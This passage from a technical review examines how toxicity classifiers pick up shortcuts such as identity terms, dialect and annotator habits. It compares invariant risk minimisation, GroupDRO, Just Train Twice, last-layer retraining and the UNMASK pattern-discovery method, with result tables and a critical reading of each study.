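1. A generator selects some of the words in a tweet, called the rationale, and hides the rest.
2. A first predictor estimates toxicity from the rationale alone.
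3. A second predictor gets the rationale and the tweet's environment.

If the second predictor does better, the selected words mean different things in different environments. The generator therefore minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_1 + \mathcal{L}_{reg} + \lambda \max(0,\ \mathcal{L}_1 - \mathcal{L}_2),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_1$ and $\mathcal{L}_2$ are the losses of the two predictors and $\mathcal{L}_{reg}$ keeps the rationale short and in continuous stretches. Only the generator and the first predictor classify new tweets.

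Chuang and colleagues used the same Founta tweets as Zhou and colleagues. They divided the tweets into environments by kind of trigger word in the lexical version and by inferred dialect in the dialect version. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns are false positive rates.

| Method | F1, all tweets | Identity mentions | Swear words | AAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.7 | 8.4 | 63.4 | 16.9 |
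| All trigger words deleted | 90.9 | 18.3 | 61.7 | 18.7 |
| Invariant rationales, lexical | 91.0 | 3.4 | 61.1 | 19.6 |
| Invariant rationales, dialect | 91.0 | 3.4 | 57.9 | 14.0 |

False positives on harmless identity mentions fell by more than half, whereas deleting the words doubled these errors. But F1 on tweets with identity mentions also fell, from 90.1 to about 86. Since false positives went down, the new models must have missed more of the toxic tweets. Chuang and colleagues suggest that the drop in F1 may be due to how few tweets mention identities and to errors in those tweets' labels.

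The lexical version also raised the false-positive rate on AAE, so the choice of environments determines which bias shrinks. Relabelling by translation had lowered that rate to 12.7%, but with a larger language model. The comparison with ordinary training may also overstate the new method's advantage, because Chuang and colleagues saved several versions of each new model and picked the one with the fewest false positives on validation data. They don't describe a similar choice for the ordinary model.

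### Environments from a classifier's mistakes

Both studies relied on knowing in advance which groups or dialects mattered. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2021), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, tried to find the environments automatically. They trained an ordinary classifier, then held it fixed and divided the training data into two environments that made its IRMv1 penalty as large as possible. Finally, they trained a new model to do well in both.

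For toxicity they used a faster method, which in practice put the ordinary classifier's mistakes in one environment and all other comments in the other. If the classifier flags every comment with "gay", as in the example of 10,000 comments, the 90 harmless mentions would go into their own environment, where the word would no longer predict toxicity. The 40 wrongly labelled comments would stay in the other environment, because the classifier's predictions match their labels.

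On a version of Civil Comments, worst-group accuracy rose from 61.6% to 67.0%, compared with 69.8% for a model trained with group labels. Average accuracy fell from 92.0% to 90.5%. Creager and colleagues trained the second model by minimising the loss of the worse environment, so the worst-group gain doesn't come from the IRM penalty. They still used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings.

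Inferring environments works only if the first classifier relies on the shortcut. Creager and colleagues showed this on images of handwritten digits, where colour was the shortcut and shape the core cue. When they made the labels reliable enough for ordinary training to learn shape, the inferred environments made shape look unstable, and the second classifier performed poorly. Without knowing what a toxicity classifier has learned, a researcher can't be sure which case applies.

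### Nine reversed shortcuts

Newer evidence is more favourable to IRM, although none of it comes from toxicity data. Grunenwald and colleagues combined the three ways a shortcut can arise, described at the start, with three tasks: judging whether book reviews are helpful, sorting news by topic, and telling thrillers from romances by plot summary. For the label-generated shortcut, they inserted words such as "moon" or "sun" throughout each text. These words agreed with the label 70% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. They also corrupted 20% of the labels so that the real content would not predict the label much better than the shortcut did.

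They froze the language model DistilBERT, using its representation of each text unchanged, and trained only one layer on top. The table gives percentage accuracy on reversed test data, with ordinary training first and IRM second.

| Origin of the shortcut | Book reviews | News | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label generates it | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| A common cause | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
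| Selection | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

IRM gained between 6.9 and 58.1 points. On data like the training data, where the shortcut still worked, it lost between 2.2 and 11.7. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, even a small difference between the environments was often enough for IRM to help, and larger differences helped more. When the environments are identical, IRM has no differences to use, so it performs the same as ordinary training.

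The results for a common cause are the least reliable. Grunenwald and colleagues ran a separate search to choose $\lambda$, judging each value by accuracy on reversed data. They write that IRM consistently beat ordinary training in that search, but their table shows ordinary training ahead in all 12 common-cause settings. The search averaged over several strengths of the shortcut, which may explain the conflict with the main results. Common-cause shortcuts matter for toxicity because events such as a terrorist attack can produce them.

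They also tried two less artificial shortcuts. The first was gender in short biographies, where the task was to tell a profession held mostly by men from one held mostly by women. The person's gender matched the profession's majority 99% of the time in one environment, 80% in the other and never in the test data. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions rose from 43% to 79%. Accuracy on attorneys and paralegals, the pair with the most similar biographies, rose from 8% to only 47%.

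The second shortcut was an actor's name. Grunenwald and colleagues put Morgan Freeman into film reviews that were mostly positive and Adam Sandler into reviews that were mostly negative. They then measured how much accuracy fell when a review contained the misleading name:

| Training method | Overall accuracy | Average fall | Fall, negative reviews | Fall, positive reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
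| Ordinary training | 73.9% | 18.6 points | 22.1 points | 15.1 points |
| IRM, $\lambda = 10$ | 74.5% | 14.6 points | 17.9 points | 11.4 points |
| IRM, $\lambda = 75$ | 72.6% | 6.1 points | 12.4 points | −0.1 points |
| IRM, $\lambda = 100$ | 70.4% | 4.9 points | 14.8 points | −5.1 points |

The strongest penalty gives the smallest average fall only because two errors partly cancel. The model still did nearly 15 points worse on negative reviews with Freeman's name. Positive reviews became easier to classify when they contained Sandler's name, so the model had begun to treat his name as a sign of praise. If the same thing happened with an identity term, the classifier would treat the mention of a group as a sign that a comment is harmless and miss abuse of that group.

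### Environments that nobody built

In all of these successes, researchers built the environments around a shortcut they already knew about. Results are much weaker without that knowledge. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) collected ten datasets in which training and test data differ for natural reasons, such as tumour images from different hospitals or product reviews by different users. Existing methods did not close the performance gap these differences cause, and Grunenwald and colleagues summarise the benchmark as showing no consistent advantage for IRM.

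In *IRM—when it works and when it doesn't*, Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) tested IRM on progressively more natural shortcuts, using the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. In a toy version with single letters, ordinary training scored 0% on reversed data and IRM scored 100%. With real sentences and an inserted marker, ordinary training scored 79.2% and IRM scored 83.5%.

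For a natural shortcut they used SNLI, where the second sentence often gives away the answer by itself. They trained a model on the second sentences alone and used its successes and failures to build two environments, in which the shortcut was right for 70% and 90% of the examples it applied to. They then trained all of BERT, not just a final layer. Where the shortcut misleads, IRM raised accuracy from 62.6% to 65.1%, about the same as the variation between its own runs. Where the shortcut helps, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 91.4%. (Annotators had also agreed less on the misleading examples, so unreliable labels may limit what any method can achieve there.)

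On two test sets made by other researchers, IRM did no better than ordinary training. With smaller training sets, some runs produced models with near-chance accuracy. Dranker and colleagues found that IRM lost its advantage when the shortcut was weak, when few examples contained it, or when there was little data. This is discouraging for using IRM on identity terms, which are rare. "Gay" appears in 2% of the comments in the 10,000-comment example, whereas the natural shortcuts in these experiments applied to 52% and 82% of the training data.

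Model size may matter too. A large model can fit every training label almost perfectly, so its loss is close to zero in every environment, whichever cues it uses. *Malign Overfitting* (2022) notes that the IRMv1 penalty cannot distinguish between such models. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only one layer, which makes such a close fit less likely, and they left fully trained language models to future work.

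Real platforms also differ in how much abuse they contain, whereas Adragna et al. and Grunenwald et al. kept the classes balanced. Suppose an insult appears in 80% of toxic comments and 2% of harmless ones on every platform. In Wulczyn et al.'s random sample of Wikipedia comments, where 0.9% were attacks, about 27% of comments containing the insult would be toxic. Among the comments they collected around user blocks, where 16.9% were attacks, the figure would be 89%. The insult would therefore look like an unstable cue, and a strong penalty would reduce the classifier's reliance on it.

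## Training for the worst-served group: CivilComments-WILDS

Some methods train the classifier to make fewer mistakes on whichever group it serves worst, without trying to find stable cues. Researchers usually compare these methods on CivilComments-WILDS, the toxicity dataset in the WILDS benchmark. It has about 269,000 training comments from Civil Comments, and its test comments come from different news articles.

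Besides a toxicity label, each comment has eight labels that record whether it mentions each of these identities: male, female, LGBTQ, Christian, Muslim, other religions, black and white. Each identity forms one group with the toxic label and one with the non-toxic label, which makes 16 groups. The groups overlap, so the non-toxic comment "What do Black and LGBT people have to do with bicycle licensing?" belongs to two of them. Comments that mention none of the identities are not in any group.

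When Koh and colleagues trained DistilBERT with standard methods, it classified 92.2% of the test comments correctly overall, but only 56.0% in the group where it was least accurate.

### GroupDRO, Just Train Twice and Deep Feature Reweighting

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation) minimises the largest group loss instead of the average loss:

$$\min_f\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g}\ell_i(f)$$

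Here $n_g$ is the number of training comments in group $g$. In the example of 10,000 comments, the 90 harmless mentions of "gay" make up 0.9% of the terms in the average loss, but GroupDRO treats them as a group of their own. A classifier that gets all 90 wrong therefore has the worst possible score.

Large networks can fit every training example so closely that no group has much loss left, which makes this objective ineffective, as it does the IRM penalty. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) encountered this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* and got GroupDRO to work by penalising large weights more strongly or stopping training early. Worst-group accuracy then rose by 10 to 40 points on one language task and two image tasks.

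GroupDRO needs to know the group of every training comment. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this requirement with a method (JTT for short) that has three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier for a short time.
2. Collect the training comments that it misclassifies, called the error set $E$.
3. Train a new classifier on data in which each comment from the error set appears $\lambda$ times.

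The second classifier therefore minimises

$$\lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell_i(f) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell_i(f).$$

If the first classifier flags every comment containing "gay" and gets everything else right, the error set consists of the 90 harmless comments that contain the word. With $\lambda = 10$, they count as 900 comments, which lowers the toxicity rate among comments with the word from 55% to 11%, close to the overall rate.

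Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) keeps the ordinary classifier and replaces only its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that networks often learn the core features even when they rely on a shortcut. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds that usually match the type of bird. An ordinary network classified 73.8% of the worst group correctly, but 93.7% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. The network could evidently recognise the birds, but its last layer gave the background too much weight.

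DFR trains the new last layer on a sample with equally sized groups. In the 10,000-comment example, this means taking all 90 harmless mentions of "gay" and 90 comments from each of the other three groups. Half of the comments with the word are then toxic, as are half of those without it, so the word alone no longer predicts the label. The groups in CivilComments-WILDS overlap, so Kirichenko and colleagues assigned each comment to the smallest group that contained it.

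The methods differ in how much group information they need. Researchers hold back a smaller set of comments from training, called validation comments, and use them to choose settings such as $\lambda$. The DFR figures below come from Kirichenko and colleagues, and the others from Liu and colleagues.

| Method | Group labels on training comments | Group labels on validation comments | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
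|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | For choosing settings | 57.4% | 92.6% |
| Just Train Twice | None | For choosing settings | 69.3% | 91.1% |
| GroupDRO | All comments | For choosing settings | 69.9% | 88.9% |
| DFR | None | For choosing settings and training the last layer | 70.1% | 87.2% |

GroupDRO cannot handle overlapping groups, so Liu and colleagues gave it only four, based on the toxicity label and on whether a comment mentions any of the eight identities.

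JTT depends heavily on group labels in the validation set. On Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% when Liu and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy rather than worst-group accuracy. A small validation set can be enough, as 119 labelled pictures were on Waterbirds, but someone still has to decide which groups to label.

### The worst group is missed abuse

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) report that their ordinarily trained BERT did worst on toxic comments that mention Christians, with an accuracy of about 59%. This is surprising because one would expect the worst group to be harmless comments that the classifier flags for mentioning an identity.

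Toxic comments are rare in Civil Comments, so ordinary training produces a classifier that tends not to flag comments. Any method that gives toxic comments more weight will make it flag more comments and raise its accuracy on the toxic groups, whether or not it reduces the classifier's reliance on identity terms. Higher accuracy on those groups in the table therefore doesn't by itself show that a method reduced this reliance.

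Several results suggest that much of the improvement comes about in this way. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the toxic and non-toxic labels gives about the same worst-group accuracy as GroupDRO on this dataset. Koh and colleagues got 66.3% with IRM, but they attribute the gain to their implementation, which also sampled comments from small groups more often.

JTT's error set also suggests this. It contained 96.9% of the worst group's training comments, but these made up only 7.8% of the set. Since the worst group was 0.9% of the training data, the error set must have been about 11% of the data, which is large enough to hold most of the toxic comments. Similarly, Liu and colleagues found that the error set on Waterbirds contained a disproportionate number of waterbirds, even those pictured on water, and suggest this was because waterbirds were the rarer class.

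Higher worst-group accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a classifier has stopped using a shortcut. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested DFR on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and similarly concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Finding the groups automatically

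All of these methods still need a person to name the identities, if only for the validation data. UNMASK is an attempt to find the groups without one. Ravuru and Srivastava start from an ordinarily trained classifier and a balanced sample of 5,000 training comments, and proceed as follows:

1. **Propose patterns.** The language model GPT-4o reads the comments in small batches, without their labels, and suggests superficial patterns that might predict a label. It writes each pattern as a line of code that returns true or false for any comment, for instance by checking whether it contains "idiot" or "stupid". This produced 1,695 candidates.
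2. **Repair and merge them.** A second language model, Qwen3-32B, checks that the code matches its description, and GPT-4o corrects it if not. After merging near-duplicates, 223 patterns remained.
3. **Filter them statistically.** On 70% of the sample, a pattern must go with a label more often than chance would explain, with an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and a correction for the number of tests. It must then pass again on the other 30%. Ravuru and Srivastava ranked the survivors by odds ratio, coverage and precision, and kept ten.
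4. **Check for over-prediction.** If a pattern goes with the toxic label, the classifier must flag harmless comments that contain it more often than comments without it.
5. **Edit the pattern out.** GPT-4o rewrites comments to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label the same. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks the label.
6. **Build the groups.** The same lines of code sort the training comments into groups for DFR, by label and by whether the pattern is present.

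The fifth step is a counterfactual edit used as a causal test. For $m$ comments $x_j$ and their edited versions $x'_j$, the average effect on the classifier is

$$\overline{\Delta p} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big[p(\text{toxic} \mid x'_j) - p(\text{toxic} \mid x_j)\big].$$

Ravuru and Srivastava say the classifier exploits a pattern if removing it lowers the probability by more than three percentage points and the fall is statistically significant.

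They first tried the method on MNLI, a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. There the edits separated patterns in the data from patterns that a model uses. BERT exploited nine of the ten patterns, such as shared words and negation, while RoBERTa exploited only six. The pattern with the highest odds ratio, about 10, failed the test on both models. (This failure is weak evidence, since the test had only 27 edited pairs for that pattern and would probably have missed a real effect of the size it measured.)

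### Ten patterns in Civil Comments

On CivilComments-WILDS, both models exploited all ten patterns. The table shows how far the predicted probability of toxicity fell, in percentage points, for one training run of each model.

| Pattern | Benchmark identities in its word list | Fall, BERT | Fall, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derogatory terms ("idiot", "stupid") | None | 66.8 | 65.6 |
| Names of ethnic, religious or racial groups | Black, white, Christian, Muslim | 52.1 | 51.0 |
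| Terms related to racism or supremacy | Black, white | 49.5 | 49.2 |
| Sexual orientation terms | LGBTQ | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| Racial or ethnic identifiers | Black, white | 48.5 | 47.8 |
| Social issues (racism, sexism) | None | 48.3 | 48.4 |
| Mentions of race or ethnicity | Black, white | 46.3 | 45.2 |
| Religious keywords | Christian, Muslim, other religions | 43.0 | 42.6 |
| Frequent use of "you" | None | 39.7 | 40.1 |
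| Interjections | None | 24.3 | 28.4 |

The patterns cover six of the benchmark's eight identities, all except "male" and "female". GPT-4o was given no identity labels, but its training data probably included discussions of this bias. The method therefore saves the work of annotation but probably still relies on human knowledge.

These effects are upper limits because the edits usually removed patterns together when a comment contained several of them. A comment about "stupid Muslims" could lose both words, and the whole fall would count towards each pattern. Ravuru and Srivastava also ran a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others. On BERT, nine of the ten patterns passed and interjections failed.

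### Do discovered groups match hand-labelled ones?

Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained BERT's last layer on groups built from the nine patterns and compared this with simpler ways of finding groups. The figures are averages over three training runs, with the standard deviation after the ± sign.

| Source of the groups | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 58.97% ± 1.32 | 92.59% |
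| Ten single words most associated with a label | 64.80% ± 6.91 | 90.44% |
| Single words that pass the statistical filter | 68.19% ± 0.85 | 90.51% |
| GPT-4o's suggestions, unfiltered | 65.10% ± 4.21 | 89.71% |
| UNMASK, all ten patterns | 70.67% ± 2.79 | – |
| UNMASK, nine patterns | 71.84% ± 1.94 | 90.99% |

Using all ten patterns raised RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy from 55.66% to 72.12%. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that their groups match the hand-labelled ones, which Kirichenko and colleagues had used to reach 70.1%.

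It is fair to conclude that discovered groups match hand-labelled ones, but not that they beat them. The 70.1% for hand-labelled groups comes from the earlier paper, which trained the last layer on validation data and started from a weaker classifier, with a worst-group accuracy of 55.6%. The hand-labelled groups therefore added 14.5 points and the discovered ones 12.9. Discovered groups may have reduced overall accuracy by less, but confirming this would require testing both with the same classifier and training procedure.

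It is less clear that finding the identities caused the improvement. The ten single words in the second row were all insults, and none referred to an identity. Balancing the data on them still produced nearly half of UNMASK's gain on average, although results varied widely between runs. This is easier to explain if much of the gain comes from making half of the retraining comments toxic, which every version of the method does, than if it comes from breaking the link between identities and toxicity.

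UNMASK's lead of 3.65 points over the filtered single words suggests that its patterns help. With all ten patterns, the lead shrinks to about 2.5 points, which is less than the standard deviation across UNMASK's runs. A control that balances only the labels would show how much the patterns contribute, but Ravuru and Srivastava do not report one.

The causal test contributed little here. It excluded one pattern for BERT, and worst-group accuracy rose by 1.17 points, well within the variation between runs. Excluding the same pattern did not help RoBERTa.

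### Using a cue is not the same as misusing it

Derogatory language has the largest effect of the ten patterns, all of which Ravuru and Srivastava describe as spurious. By the definitions used here, though, it is a core feature, at least when aimed at a person. Calling someone an idiot is about as clear a case of toxicity as the dataset contains, so a classifier should become less confident that a comment is toxic when the insult is removed.

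The edits can show that a model uses a feature, but not that it is wrong to do so, and the other steps don't settle this either. A core feature will pass the statistical filter because it predicts the label. It will usually pass the over-prediction check too, since any imperfect classifier that uses insults will sometimes flag a harmless comment such as "I made a stupid mistake". The only real safeguard is the instruction in the first step's prompt to leave out patterns that are essential to the task, and GPT-4o included insults despite that instruction.

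Ravuru and Srivastava ran UNMASK on two sets of film reviews, IMDB and SST-2, and again found ten patterns in each, made up of words such as "excellent" and "worst". They could test eight patterns on IMDB and five on SST-2. BERT relied on none of the patterns tested, and removing the words changed its predictions by less than one point on average.

They write that they expected this, because sentiment words are what the task measures. But insults are what a toxicity task measures, at least in part, and removing them had the largest effect of all. If being central to the task explains a result of zero for "excellent", it cannot also be compatible with a fall of 67 points for "idiot". (An appendix to the paper gives a different explanation, that the models have learned to ignore these words. It would be odd for a sentiment classifier to ignore "excellent".)

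A more likely explanation is that the edits have to preserve the label. When GPT-4o removes "excellent" from a favourable review, it must keep the review favourable, so other praise remains or replaces the word. The classifier responds to that praise, so its prediction barely changes. If this is right, zero means only that the classifier does not depend on those particular words.

The result for insults can then mean two things, depending on the edit. Suppose the original comment is "You are an idiot". If it is changed to "You are mistaken", it is no longer toxic, and the lower score is correct. If it is changed to "Your parents must be ashamed of you", it is still toxic, and a large fall in the score would show that the classifier recognises abuse mainly by its stock vocabulary.

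There is some evidence for the second meaning. A graduate-level reviewer checked 50 of the edited toxicity comments and judged that the label was still correct for 49. But this was a single reviewer, and only five of the 50 edits involved derogatory terms.

Even if the classifier depends too much on stock insults, DFR is a doubtful remedy. Its balanced sample for this pattern contains as many harmless comments with "idiot" as toxic ones, which trains the last layer to treat the word as unrelated to toxicity. This is the same mistake as balancing a dataset until a slur no longer predicts abuse. Pooling the sample with those for the other eight patterns weakens the effect, and average accuracy fell by only 1.6 points. However, insults that mention none of the eight identities are in none of the 16 groups, so worst-group accuracy would not change if the classifier began to miss them. Ravuru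 and Srivastava do not report an obvious comparison, a version of UNMASK without the derogatory terms.

The evidence on identity terms is more convincing, because earlier studies had already found the same bias, but the edits test only one side of it. Scores can fall by an average of 50 points only if they start high, so the classifier probably rated most of the edited comments as toxic. Many may have attacked a group, in which case the group's name is part of what made them toxic.

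In Joshi and colleagues' terms, removing a word tests whether it is necessary for the classifier's prediction. Inserting "Muslim" into a harmless comment and checking whether the score rises would test whether the word is sufficient. The insertion test is closer to the error users complain about, but UNMASK does not include such a test.

### Fewer false alarms and more missed abuse

Ravuru and Srivastava also used their patterns for product-of-experts training, in which a bias-only model learns the shortcut so that the main model relies on it less. Here UNMASK had a worst-group accuracy of 65.96%, lower than the 69.34% for the ten single words.

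UNMASK was more accurate than the average of the three simpler pattern-finding methods on all eight groups of harmless comments, by 0.12 to 6.10 points, with the largest gains on comments that mention black or LGBTQ people. But it was less accurate on all eight groups of toxic comments, by 0.90 to 5.86 points. In comments that mention the eight identities, the new classifier therefore raised fewer false alarms but missed more abuse.

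Ravuru and Srivastava take this as a sign that their patterns suppress the link between identity and toxicity more strongly. That would produce the result, since a classifier that gives less weight to "gay" will assign lower scores to both harmless and abusive comments containing the word. A general tendency to flag fewer comments would also produce it. Comparing scores on comments that mention no identity could separate the two explanations, but the 16 groups do not include those comments.

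In either case, the training mostly moved errors from one kind of comment to another. Averaged over all 16 groups, accuracy was 77.64% with UNMASK's patterns, 78.07% with single words and 77.67% with ordinary training. A site that adopted UNMASK's version would delete fewer harmless comments about gay people but leave up more toxic ones about them. Both errors affect the same people, and worst-group accuracy alone does not show the trade-off between them.

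No training method was best on both toxicity classification and MNLI, a sentence-pair task. On HANS, a test designed to mislead models that rely on shared words, a variant of product-of-experts training raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%. Retraining only the last layer did not help on MNLI. Ravuru and Srivastava suggest that it works for toxicity because identity terms mostly push predictions towards a single class, while the shortcuts in MNLI are spread across three classes.

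They also applied the discovery steps to RewardBench 2, a dataset of preferred and rejected chatbot answers. It is used to test reward models, which score answers during chatbot training. In the dataset's safety section, apologetic language was associated with the preferred answer (odds ratio 25.5), but they did not test whether any reward model relies on such language.

### When the group labels contain an annotator's mistakes

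All of these methods treat the toxicity labels as correct, and training for the worst group can give wrong labels more influence. In the example of 10,000 comments, 40 of the 110 toxic labels on comments with "gay" come from one annotator's habit. A perfect classifier would label those 40 comments non-toxic and score only 64% on the group of comments with the word that are labelled toxic. GroupDRO would treat this as the worst group and push the classifier to learn the annotator's habit.

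The other two methods have the same weakness. DFR would draw 90 comments from that group, about 33 of them with the wrong label. JTT would do no harm if its first classifier flagged every mention of "gay", because the 40 comments would then count as correctly classified. But if the first classifier ignored the word, those 40 comments would enter the error set, and with $\lambda = 10$ the annotator's mistakes would each count ten times.

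UNMASK would not detect the problem, because its patterns describe only the text and its statistics use the merged labels. Wrong labels may also be one reason the best results on CivilComments-WILDS are all close to 70%, though none of these studies tests that.

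## Classifiers that learn who wrote or labelled the data

An annotator's habit can mislead a classifier only if the classifier can learn it. The clearest evidence that classifiers learn such habits comes from outside toxicity detection. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) studied three datasets of examples created by crowdworkers. MNLI has 402,517 sentence pairs by 380 people, CommonsenseQA has 11,096 questions by 132 people, and OpenBookQA has 5,457 science questions by 84 people. In the two smaller datasets, a few people wrote most of the questions.

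### Recognising an annotator's writing

Geva and colleagues first gave BERT the annotator's identity as an extra input. This should not help if the examples depend only on the task.

| Dataset | Accuracy without identity | Accuracy with identity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 52.2% | 56.4% | 0.018 |
| CommonsenseQA | 53.6% | 55.3% | 0.12 |
| MNLI | 82.9% | 84.5% | below 0.001 |

Accuracy rose on all three datasets, although the gain on CommonsenseQA could be due to chance.

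They then trained BERT to predict which of the five most productive annotators had written an example, or whether it was someone else. On CommonsenseQA, its F1 scores for these five ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. The score reached 0.8 for the person who had written 24% of OpenBookQA, but stayed below 0.5 on MNLI. A model can therefore often identify the annotator from the text alone.

For the third test, they held out everything that five of the less productive annotators had written, trained on the rest, and compared the result with a random split of the same size. They repeated this with five different sets of annotators. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was lower every time, by 12 to 23 points. Results were mixed on CommonsenseQA (from 10 points lower to 7 higher) and MNLI (from 5 lower to 3 higher). Some of the held-out sets contained fewer than 50 questions, so the individual figures are rough, but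 five large drops are unlikely to be due to chance.

A drop could also mean that the held-out people wrote harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues held out one productive annotator at a time and then moved 10% to 30% of that person's examples into the training data, keeping its size constant. If the questions were simply hard, this should change little. Accuracy rose by 10 to 20 points for all the annotators tested on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, but hardly at all on MNLI, which is much larger and depends less on a few people. The model had evidently been missing something specific to each annotator. (It may have been partly subject matter, if people kept writing about the same things.)

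### From writing to labelling

Toxicity datasets have the same problem with comment authors. According to *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (2021), the two users who wrote most of the hate speech in Waseem and Hovy's tweet dataset appear in both the training and the test data. *You Are What You Tweet* (2020) describes how an earlier team addressed this by capping the number of tweets per user, adding hateful tweets from another dataset, and putting all of each user's tweets in either the training or the test data.

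The annotators are a different matter, because they usually only label what others wrote. Their habits leave no trace in the wording and affect only the link from text to label. If $z$ stands for the annotator, a classifier trained on everyone's labels is trained towards

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z).$$

Here $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the probability that annotator $z$ gives comment $x$ the label $y$, and $p(z \mid x)$ is the probability that $z$ is the person who labels it.

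In the example of 10,000 comments, suppose the annotator who marks every mention of "gay" as toxic labelled 62 of the 200 comments containing the word. The other annotators labelled the remaining 138 and marked 48 of them, or 35%, as toxic. The combined rate is 0.31 × 100% + 0.69 × 35%, or 55% as before. If comments are assigned to annotators at random, the classifier can't predict from the text who labelled a comment, so it learns the combined rate.

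An artefact can also enter through $p(z \mid x)$, if certain comments go to certain people. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, found this in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus of social-media comments. Comments with many misspellings, slang words or non-Latin characters happened to have more Hindu annotators, who tended to rate them as not hateful. A classifier trained on these labels could learn to treat unusual spelling as a sign that a comment is harmless.

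### Same comments, different annotators

The earlier dialect experiment changed what annotators knew about a tweet. Other studies keep the comments the same and change who labels them.

In *Identifying and Measuring Annotator Bias Based on Annotators' Demographic Characteristics*, Al Kuwatly, Wich and Groh (2020) did this with the Wikipedia data on personal attacks. They had demographic information for 2,190 of the 4,053 crowdworkers who labelled it. For each characteristic, they picked comments that at least six people from each of two groups had labelled. They trained 20 DistilBERT classifiers on labels from six people in one group and 20 on labels from six people in the other. The table shows the classifiers' average F1 on test labels from three members of each group.

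| Annotators compared | Comments | F1 | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men / women | 5,501 | 0.829 / 0.838 | 0.83 |
| English as first language / other | 2,547 | 0.816 / 0.764 | 0.001 |
| Under 30 / over 30 | 8,478 | 0.863 / 0.883 | below 0.001 |
| Up to high school / beyond | 3,968 | 0.873 / 0.839 | below 0.001 |

Al Kuwatly and colleagues conclude that language, age and education bias the labels, while gender does not. But if two groups had different standards, classifiers trained on a group's own labels should predict those labels better than classifiers trained on the other group's. Instead, for all three characteristics, one group's classifiers did better on both groups' labels. For example, classifiers trained on native speakers' labels reached an F1 of 0.818 on non-native speakers' labels, while those trained on non-native speakers' own labels reached only 0.786.

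So the groups may differ more in how consistently or how often they mark attacks than in what they consider an attack. Classifiers trained on native speakers' labels did find more of the attacks. Without a comparison with randomly formed groups, it is unclear how much of each difference comes from the particular people who labelled these comments.

Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues (2022) collected new labels for *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* A recruitment company assembled three pools of American raters aged 18 to 35: African American raters, LGBTQ raters, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 Civil Comments, producing 382,500 annotations. The researchers sampled two thirds of the comments for mentions of one of the two groups.

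The rater pools differed little on average. The odds that a control rater called a comment toxic were 0.96 times those of an LGBTQ rater and 0.99 times those of an African American rater, and the second difference was not significant. The gap was wider for threats, with odds ratios of 0.82 relative to the LGBTQ pool and 0.71 relative to the African American pool. Control raters were slightly more likely than African American raters to label a comment an insult, with an odds ratio of 1.07.

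Pools of annotators can differ little on average yet disagree strongly on individual comments, because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out. Goyal and colleagues found that each specialised pool's average toxicity rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for over 12% of comments. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly.

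Some of this disagreement must be chance, since each average rests on five people. If individual ratings of a comment have a standard deviation of one point, the averages of two pools with identical standards will still differ by at least a point on more than 10% of comments. Comments about identity may also be more contentious within every pool. A second control pool would have shown how much disagreement to expect between pools that don't differ in identity.

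The extreme cases suggest that the differences between the rater groups are not all chance. Four of five control raters called "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic, and no LGBTQ rater did. All five LGBTQ raters, but no control rater, called a comment describing homosexuality as a deviation from normal behaviour toxic. But these examples come from the 100 comments with the largest differences, so they are weak evidence about typical comments.

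Recruitment may have made the pools more alike than the communities they came from. Candidates had to answer at least 75% of 50 screening questions correctly, and they read an explanation whenever they got one wrong. The company then chose the highest scorers. Goyal and colleagues kept ambiguous examples about the two groups out of the screening, which should have limited the effect.

They also trained one BERT model on each pool's labels:

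| Test data | AUC, control labels | AUC, LGBTQ labels | AUC, African American labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial sentences | 0.973 | 0.987 | 0.972 |
| HateCheck, a hate-speech test set | 0.746 | 0.792 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments | 0.903 | 0.869 | 0.914 |

The model trained on LGBTQ labels did best on the first two sets and worst on the third, whose labels come from ordinary crowdworkers. The ranking of the pools therefore depends partly on who labelled the test data. Only one model was trained per pool, so some of the differences may also come from variation between training runs.

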